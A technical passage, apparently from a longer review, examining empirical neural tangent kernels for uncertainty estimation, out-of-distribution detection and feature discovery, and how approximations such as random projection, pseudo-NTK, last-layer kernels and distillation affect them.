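Wenger and colleagues' experiments on uncertainty illustrate the difference. They used contextual bandits, a type of problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and sees the reward only for that action. The agent gives each action the score

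predicted reward + γ × standard deviation

and takes the action with the highest score. A larger γ makes it try uncertain actions more often. The standard deviation came from the empirical kernel at the trained parameters, as in the linearised Laplace approximation, so this part of the method relies on the trained-kernel claim. A method called NeuralUCB also provides a formula for γ, which depends on the fixed-kernel claim.

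With that formula, γ grew so large that the agent did almost nothing but explore. It often did no better than choosing at random, and increasing the width from 100 to 1,024 units made no visible difference. The original NeuralUCB experiments had used a constant γ instead. The best constant that Wenger and colleagues tried was 0.01, but nobody could have known that in advance. They got nearly the same performance by fitting the scale of the variance as the data arrived, using the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the data it has seen.

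The error bars from the trained kernel were therefore usable once they had the right scale. But 0.01 was the smallest value tested, and it gives uncertainty very little influence on the choice of action. Perhaps these problems, which came from ordinary classification data sets, need little exploration. If so, the results would show only that the theoretical scale is wrong, not that the error bars are good.

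The trained-kernel claim also holds only for small enough changes to the parameters, since the linearisation becomes less accurate as the changes grow. In the linearised Laplace approximation, parameters that the training data don't constrain keep all of their prior variance. The error bars are widest for inputs whose predictions depend most on these parameters, which is also where the linearisation is most likely to be wrong. The error bars can still be useful, because a linearised network with good tangent features can be a good model in its own right, but they may not match how the original network would behave.

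Error bars from a single trained kernel also ignore the possibility that training could have produced different features, because the Gaussian-process formula treats the kernel as given. In another experiment, Fort and colleagues made two copies of a partly trained network and finished training them on the same data in different random orders. When they made the copies after the first few passes through the data, the error stayed low along the straight line between the two final sets of parameters. When they made the copies earlier, the error rose along that line, and the copies disagreed on more test images.

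A method such as NUQLS covers only solutions close to one trained network, while the members of a deep ensemble start from different initial weights and can learn different features. Calculating the trained network's kernel exactly would not add those other features. They don't always matter in practice, though, since NUQLS matched or beat the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images with LeNet5.

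Some researchers make a stronger version of the trained-kernel claim, the empirical NTK hypothesis, which is that kernel regression with the final kernel approximately reproduces the function the network learned. In the essay *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, Lin notes that researchers have confirmed this in some cases but don't know in general when it is true. Reproducing a network's accuracy is not enough for work on robustness, because Loo and colleagues' frozen-kernel classifier appeared much more robust than the normally trained network its kernel came from.

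### Do the eigenvectors correspond to features?

An eigenvector of the Gram matrix assigns each input in a data set a number, which might measure how strongly the input has some property. Tsilivis and Kempe define such patterns as features. Claiming that a trained network uses the same features requires a further inference. Lin tested this inference on networks outside the lazy regime, starting with two whose workings researchers already understood.

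The first was a network with one hidden layer of 512 units that learned modular addition. It received two whole numbers, a and b, and had to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 29. Earlier work had shown that such a network solves the problem by computing sines and cosines of a and of b at 14 frequencies, then combining them into sines and cosines of a + b and a − b. Each family, such as the sines and cosines of a, contains 28 patterns.

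The kernel's eigenvalues fell sharply after the first 56 eigenvectors and again after the next 56. Each block of 56 is the size of two families. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, the first block scored 27.5 for the waves in *a*, and the second scored 26.5 for those in *a* + *b*. Random directions scored about 1.8.

The first block already matched before training, because it follows from the way the network receives its inputs. The match with the waves in a + b developed during training. This network fits its training examples long before it suddenly starts solving new ones, a pattern known as grokking. The match with the waves improved fastest at about the time the network started solving new examples.

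Lin's second example was a one-layer transformer trained on the same task. Transformers of this kind use only a few frequencies, which depend on the random initialisation. In the run Lin analysed, the frequencies were 1 and 12, and the top eigenvectors of the kernels for individual layers matched the waves at those two frequencies almost perfectly. This is stronger evidence that the kernel reflects what a network has learned, because the architecture alone doesn't determine those frequencies.

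Real language models have no known solution to compare with, so for Gemma-3-270M Lin compared the kernel's eigenvectors with grammatical properties instead. Lin used 1,024 passages of 64 tokens each from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each passage came with labels for the next word that the model predicted, such as whether it was a noun or in the past tense. For each of the 18 layers, Lin computed 25 eigenvectors of a kernel based on one of the layer's weight matrices. For comparison, Lin also took 25 directions per layer from a principal component analysis of the model's activity. For each of 14 grammatical properties, Lin picked the best direction on half of the passages and tested it on the other half.

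The kernel's eigenvectors had a higher AUROC than principal component analysis for 13 of the 14 properties, and averaged about 0.03 higher across all 14. The AUROC was 0.994 compared with 0.964 for nouns, and 0.799 compared with 0.718 for plurals. The exception was the third person, at 0.841 compared with 0.859. The choice of properties may have favoured the kernel, because they all describe the word the model is about to produce. The kernel comes from the gradients of the model's outputs, while principal component analysis uses only the model's internal activity.

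Lin acknowledges that the results are correlations. Nobody has shown that changing a network along one of these directions changes its behaviour in the expected way. The model and the sample were also small, and the stories were simple. Lin did not compare the eigenvectors with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features, reasoning that the sample was probably too small to train one.

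Lin (2026) announced in *Progress Report* on 25 November 2026 a decision to deprioritise the empirical NTK as a way to identify features. Lin had hoped to explain the result for modular addition with mean-field theory, which simplifies a large network by describing the average effect of its many units. The work included a new mean-field analysis of how the network changes during training, and aimed to find out whether two observations hold more widely: a gap opens in the eigenvalues once the network has learned the features, and the eigenvectors rotate towards those features during learning.

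The decision leaves the feature claim with strong support in two toy models, suggestive evidence from one small language model and no general theory. GradPCA doesn't need such a theory, because it needs only a kernel that separates the classes, which researchers can check directly. But an explanation of adversarial examples in terms of the kernel's eigenvectors has to show that the network itself uses the patterns in those eigenvectors, and computing more of them would not show that.

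## How far do cheaper approximations reach?

Methods such as GradPCA and NUQLS need a kernel that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and an approximate kernel might do that as well as the exact one. Researchers have approximated the kernel by compressing the gradients, combining the outputs, ignoring the earlier layers and using fewer inputs. Others use the exact kernel without storing the matrix. Researchers usually test whether an approximation still predicts the right labels. But out-of-distribution (OOD) scores and error bars depend on other parts of the kernel, so an approximation can predict labels correctly and still be useless for them.

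### Shorter gradients

A kernel value depends only on the lengths of two gradients and the angle between them, and much shorter lists of numbers can have nearly the same lengths and angles. Random projection replaces each gradient with k weighted sums of its entries, using the same random weights for every input. Mahowald and colleagues rely on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to choose k. For n gradients, if

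k > 8 ln n / ε²

then some linear projection to k numbers changes every squared distance between two gradients by at most a fraction ε. A random projection with a slightly larger k almost certainly does the same. For 10,000 inputs, ln n is 9.21, which gives these values:

| Largest error in a squared distance | Numbers per gradient | Storage for 10,000 gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 295 | 12 megabytes |
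| 10% | 7,369 | 295 megabytes |
| 5% | 29,474 | 1.2 gigabytes |
| 1% | 736,828 | 29 gigabytes |
| None (ResNet-50, no projection) | 25 million | 1 terabyte |

The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so a language model with 7 billion parameters needs no more numbers per gradient than a ResNet-50.

Projection mostly saves memory. Reducing n = 10,000 ResNet-50 gradients to k = 7,369 numbers each with an ordinary dense projection takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, while filling the 10,000 × 10,000 matrix directly takes 1.25 × 10¹⁵. Projection saves arithmetic only on larger data sets, because k grows with the logarithm of n. For the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, at the same 10% error, it takes less than 2% of the arithmetic of the direct calculation. Structured projections run faster than dense ones.

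A projection that preserves distances to within 10% can still change some kernel values by more than 10%. If two gradients of length 1 are at right angles, their kernel value is 0, but after projection to k = 7,369 numbers it is typically about 1/√k, or 0.012, in size. The error analysis by Mahowald and colleagues assumes that each kernel value changes by at most a fraction ε of itself, so a value of 0 would have to stay exactly 0. Their bound on the prediction error also contains a factor of 1/λ², where λ is the constant they add to the diagonal of the kernel matrix. They use λ = 10⁻⁴, which makes this factor 100 million. They describe the bound as very conservative.

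Error bars need a much larger k than distances do. Without label noise, an error bar depends only on the part of a new gradient that lies outside the span of the training gradients. If 10,000 independent training gradients are projected into 7,369 dimensions, they span the whole space and every error bar is zero. When k is larger than the number of independent training gradients, n, and the random weights are Gaussian, projection multiplies each variance by 1 − n/k on average. At k = 29,474 this factor is 0.66, and rescaling can correct it because it is the same for every input. So k has to grow in proportion to n, not its logarithm. Label noise relaxes this requirement, because patterns with very small eigenvalues then hardly reduce the variance.

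### One output instead of many

A kernel for C outputs has C² values for every pair of inputs. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, replace them with a single value, the pseudo-NTK. They add up the outputs, divide by √C, and use the gradient of the result:

pseudo-NTK(x, x′) = ∇s(x) · ∇s(x′), where s = (f₁ + … + f_C)/√C

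The matrix becomes C² times smaller, and solving a linear system with it takes up to C³ times less computation. For CIFAR-10, the matrix shrinks from about two terabytes to 20 gigabytes.

The pseudo-NTK treats the C outputs as separate problems that share one kernel. This is nearly correct for a wide network before training, because its outputs have independent random weights in the last layer. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that, before training, the relative error shrinks as one over the square root of the width. Their proof doesn't cover trained networks, and they found that the kernel values linking different outputs are far from zero in most practical networks. Even so, in kernel regression with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the pseudo-NTK was almost always more accurate than the full kernel, and the difference between the two shrank as the network trained.

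A reason to be careful with the pseudo-NTK of a trained classifier, though, is that it contains little about how the classifier uses the features it has learned. Under cross-entropy, the gradients with respect to the class scores always sum to zero, because the probabilities and the targets both sum to one. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the last layer's weights over the classes. The pseudo-NTK combines the learned features using this sum, which is still random after training.

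When used to estimate uncertainty, a shared kernel also gives every class score the same error bar and treats the scores as uncorrelated. The model therefore can't represent being sure that a picture shows a pet but unsure whether it is a cat or a dog. The approximation is least reliable for small eigenvalues. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that the largest eigenvalue converges to the right value as width grows, but they found no proof for the smallest. In an eight-layer convolutional network, the true smallest eigenvalue was close to zero, while the pseudo-NTK's was above 0.001. Any calculation that inverts the matrix is sensitive to this difference.

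### Only the last layer

The last-layer kernel needs no backward pass, since its gradients are features the network computes in its forward pass. Researchers have often assumed that it gives worse error bars than the full kernel. The group behind NUQLS tested this assumption in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, May 2026) and reported almost no advantage for the full kernel.

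Their theory compares the marginal likelihood of the two Gaussian processes for randomly initialised networks, as the number of training examples and the width of every layer grow in a fixed ratio. Both kernels can reach the best possible value if the layers are very wide compared with the data set, but only the full kernel can if there are far more examples than units per layer. A last layer with few weights can't fit that many arbitrary labels, so the model has to treat them as noise. For labels of variance 1 and an assumed noise variance of 0.01, the average negative log-probability per label approaches 48.6 with the last-layer kernel, while the best possible value is 1.42.

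Ordinary networks are often in this second regime. For example, a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its last layer, and ImageNet has over 600 times as many images. But the theorem uses random labels unrelated to the inputs, so the full kernel's advantage is that it can fit noise, which doesn't obviously improve error bars.

The advantage disappeared when Wilson and colleagues trained small networks and recomputed both kernels. The last-layer kernel even had the better marginal likelihood. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Gaussian process then uses the trained network's predictions as its mean. Once those predictions fit the labels, no errors remain, so the marginal likelihood is higher for the kernel with less variance at the training inputs, and it doesn't test the error bars anywhere else.

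The experiments are more convincing. They use a version of NUQLS that can add noise to all the parameters or only to the last layer. For classification, it retrains the linear copies to match the original network's class scores under squared error, which avoids the problem that cross-entropy caused for the NUQLS proof. The table gives the AUROC for separating correctly classified images from misclassified ones and from OOD ones. The score is the variance of the predicted class's probability across the copies.

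| Network and training data | Mistakes, full / last layer | OOD, full / last layer | Time, full / last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 0.879 / 0.881 | 0.946 / 0.887 | 86 s / 95 s |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.906 / 0.922 | 0.896 / 0.896 | 7.6 min / 0.6 min |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.770 / 0.826 | 0.792 / 0.838 | 7.4 min / 0.6 min |
| ResNet-50, house numbers | 0.910 / 0.915 | 0.922 / 0.904 | 92 min / 5 min |
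| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.813 / 0.811 | 0.796 / 0.773 | 22 h / 11 h |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that there is no practical difference between the full kernel and the last layer. That fits the results for mistakes, where the last layer was slightly better in five of the eight combinations they tried. For OOD images, however, the full kernel was ahead in five combinations and practically tied in a sixth. It was ahead in seven of eight when they scored images by mutual information, a related measure of how much the copies disagree. Most of these differences are small, and the results don't include the spread over repeated runs, so the full kernel's advantage on OOD images might be chance. It is still a reason not to drop the earlier layers from an OOD detector without testing.

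On seven of nine regression data sets, the last-layer version assigned higher probability to the right answers. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Over five runs, the AUROC for spotting its mistakes was 0.842 with the full kernel (standard deviation 0.015) and 0.823 with the last layer (standard deviation 0.025). The full kernel took 2.6 hours and 71 gigabytes of memory, and the last layer took 16 minutes and 21 gigabytes.

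These findings are consistent with the earlier result that a last-layer kernel underestimates uncertainty, because AUROC depends only on how a method ranks inputs, not on how wide its error bars are. In most of the image experiments, the last-layer copies also started with 10 to 100 times as much noise as the full copies. With the same noise, their error bars might well have been too narrow.

The ImageNet run also shows that a method based on the whole kernel, with all its layers and all 1,000 outputs, can produce error bars for a ResNet-50 in less than a day. The last-layer run could have been much faster, because the trained network's features don't change while the copies train, and storing them for all of ImageNet takes only about 10 gigabytes.

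Wilson and colleagues suggest that a network's uncertainty lies in how it uses its features rather than in the features themselves. But neither kernel can represent other features that training might have produced. Deep ensembles, which can represent them, had the strongest overall results in the image experiments that included ensembles.

### No stored matrix

Kernel-vector products, which multiply the kernel matrix by a vector without building the matrix, are exact apart from rounding. Larger errors arise when a method uses random vectors to estimate a quantity such as K(x, x). The typical error is about 45% with 10 random vectors and falls to about 10% with 200.

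*The Global Empirical NTK*, from May 2026, applies such products to a larger object than the usual kernel. It covers how a training step changes all the activity inside a network, not just the output, so the full matrix would have a row for every internal activity value on every input. The paper proves that this matrix factors exactly into

P (VVᵀ ⊗ I) Pᵀ

where V lists the activity that the network's weights multiply, P describes how a change at one point spreads through the rest of the network, and ⊗ I means that the same matrix VVᵀ applies to every unit. V comes from an ordinary forward pass. If the activity in V varies in only a few ways, the middle factor has a low rank, and this limits which changes a training step can make.

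The authors also checked the factorisation on the Pythia language models. Those checks covered the kernel's structure, not its use for detecting shift or estimating uncertainty.

An experiment with a small recurrent network, which processes its input step by step, shows why the minor directions of a kernel can matter. The network had to remember a point on a circle through a delay and then reproduce it. At the start of training, three patterns accounted for 95% of the variation in VVᵀ, and all of them dropped to zero during the answer period. Stochastic gradient descent learned one of the three components of the right answer and then stalled. Another network, which started with activity during the answer period, learned all three components.

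### Fewer inputs

Mahowald and colleagues combine random projection with two ways of reducing the number of inputs, and call the result the distilled NTK. Their main test uses a ResNet-18 and ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes with about 9,500 training images. The method has three stages:

1. Dataset distillation creates 500 synthetic images. An optimiser adjusts them until their internal activity in a trained network matches averages of the activity for real images. Each synthetic image gets a soft label, which spreads probability over the classes.
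2. Random projection shortens the gradients at these images.
3. Gradient distillation replaces the 500 gradients with a few weighted sums of them. It sorts the images into clusters using the kernel and takes the main eigenvectors within each cluster as weights. It then adds eigenvectors of the whole kernel that no cluster covers well.

The clusters alone would not be enough, because about 14% of the kernel's variance lay outside the directions they covered. After the third stage, kernel regression uses the weighted sums and the matching sums of labels instead of the training set.

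Using a twentieth of the images reduces the number of kernel entries by a factor of 400, and shortening each gradient from 11 million numbers to 10,000, for example, reduces the computation per entry by a factor of 1,100. Together they reduce the computation by a factor of about 440,000, not counting the work of creating the images and projecting the gradients. Mahowald and colleagues report savings of up to a factor of about 10⁵ in both time and storage. The third stage speeds up only the steps after the kernel is built, because it starts from the eigenvectors of the 500-image kernel.

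For each class, between 31 and 41 eigenvalues made up 95% of the total. These effective ranks are for a kernel on 500 synthetic images designed to summarise the data, so they don't directly give the effective rank for the 9,500 real images. With five synthetic gradients per class score, kernel regression classified 76% of test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, and agreed with the original network on 78%. Methods that select five of the existing gradients did much worse.

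The appendix adds a harder data set, ImageWoof, which consists of ten dog breeds. The network was again a ResNet-18. Accuracy was lower but also levelled off quickly as the number of gradients grew. The experiments measure only prediction accuracy, agreement with the network and properties of the kernel matrix. None of them repeats a test of shift, uncertainty or robustness, the three uses the method is meant to bring to larger models.

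### What the missing 5% can contain

A kernel that keeps 95% of its variance can predict perfectly and still fail as a detector. Suppose a training set contains 25 inputs with each of the gradients (1, 0.2, 0), (1, −0.2, 0), (−1, 0.2, 0) and (−1, −0.2, 0), and each input's label is the first entry of its gradient. The kernel matrix has two nonzero eigenvalues, 100 for the first direction and 4 for the second, so the first direction holds 96% of the total. The second direction is unrelated to the labels, so dropping it leaves every prediction unchanged.

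Now take two new inputs. Input A has the gradient (1, 0.2, 0), like a quarter of the training set. Input B has the gradient (1, 0, 0.2), which includes a direction that no training input has. With a prior variance of 1 for each parameter and label noise of variance 0.1, the Gaussian process gives these results:

| | Exact kernel | One direction kept throughout | One direction kept for the training data only |
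|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction at A and at B | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Variance at A | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.041 |
| Variance at B | 0.041 | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The exact kernel gives B about 20 times the variance of A. If we drop the second and third directions everywhere, both inputs look equally familiar. If we keep the exact value of K(x, x) and simplify only the training data, both look equally unfamiliar, because the calculation no longer includes the evidence that the second direction is normal. A detector like GradPCA can also lose the distinction between A and B. It scores A at 1 and B at 0.98 with both training directions, but scores both at 0.98 with only one.

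Replacing the training set with a few representative inputs can have a similar effect. Mahowald and colleagues show that a distilled set S can stand in for the training data through the approximation

K(x, x′) ≈ K(x, S) K(S, S)⁻¹ K(S, x′)

In the toy network from the first section, with S containing only the input 1, the approximate value of K(−1, −1) is 0 × ½ × 0 = 0, while the true value is 2. A Gaussian process with this kernel would give zero uncertainty at −1, even though the training data contain no information about that input. Methods that use such an approximation for error bars therefore need to calculate K(x, x) separately.

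The kernel is also used to estimate Data Shapley values, which measure how much each training example contributes to accuracy, averaged over many subsets of the other examples. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (November 2026) proves that a small error in the kernel matrix guarantees small errors in these values, but that matching the predictions made with the full training set does not. In one construction, the Nyström method, which approximates the kernel matrix using randomly selected training examples, very probably leaves those predictions unchanged but gets some of the values badly wrong.

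The same thing happened with real data. With the language model BERT and 2,000 film reviews, the Nyström method and an approximation that keeps the top eigenvectors had similar prediction errors. But the eigenvector method's Shapley values improved steadily as it kept more eigenvectors, while the Nyström method's sometimes stopped improving or got worse.

A low rank did no harm in a more practical test, which used BERT, the language model Llama-2 and an image classifier. The researchers gave 10% of the training examples wrong labels, then looked for these examples among those with the lowest Shapley values. With BERT on the film reviews, an approximation whose rank was 5% of the number of examples found about as many wrong labels as the full kernel did. The top eigenvectors are enough to detect a wrong label because it disagrees with the main patterns in the data, but an unfamiliar input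 may differ from the training data only in a minor direction that they leave out.

Small directions can also be misleading. In the weather models, keeping too many components removed nearly all the variance, and Wilson and colleagues argue that many of the smallest directions in the last layer might be rounding artefacts. Their method depends on losing some small directions, because on ImageNet the last-layer copies keep their noise only in directions that training hasn't reached when it stops. This corresponds to the last column of the table, where the small training directions count as unexplored. The scores on ImageNet were still good, so losing these directions didn't ruin them there. But Wilson and colleagues leave the effect of low-rank truncation on uncertainty estimates to future work. One could measure it by varying the number of directions kept and comparing the AUROC for OOD inputs,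 as well as the accuracy, at each setting.
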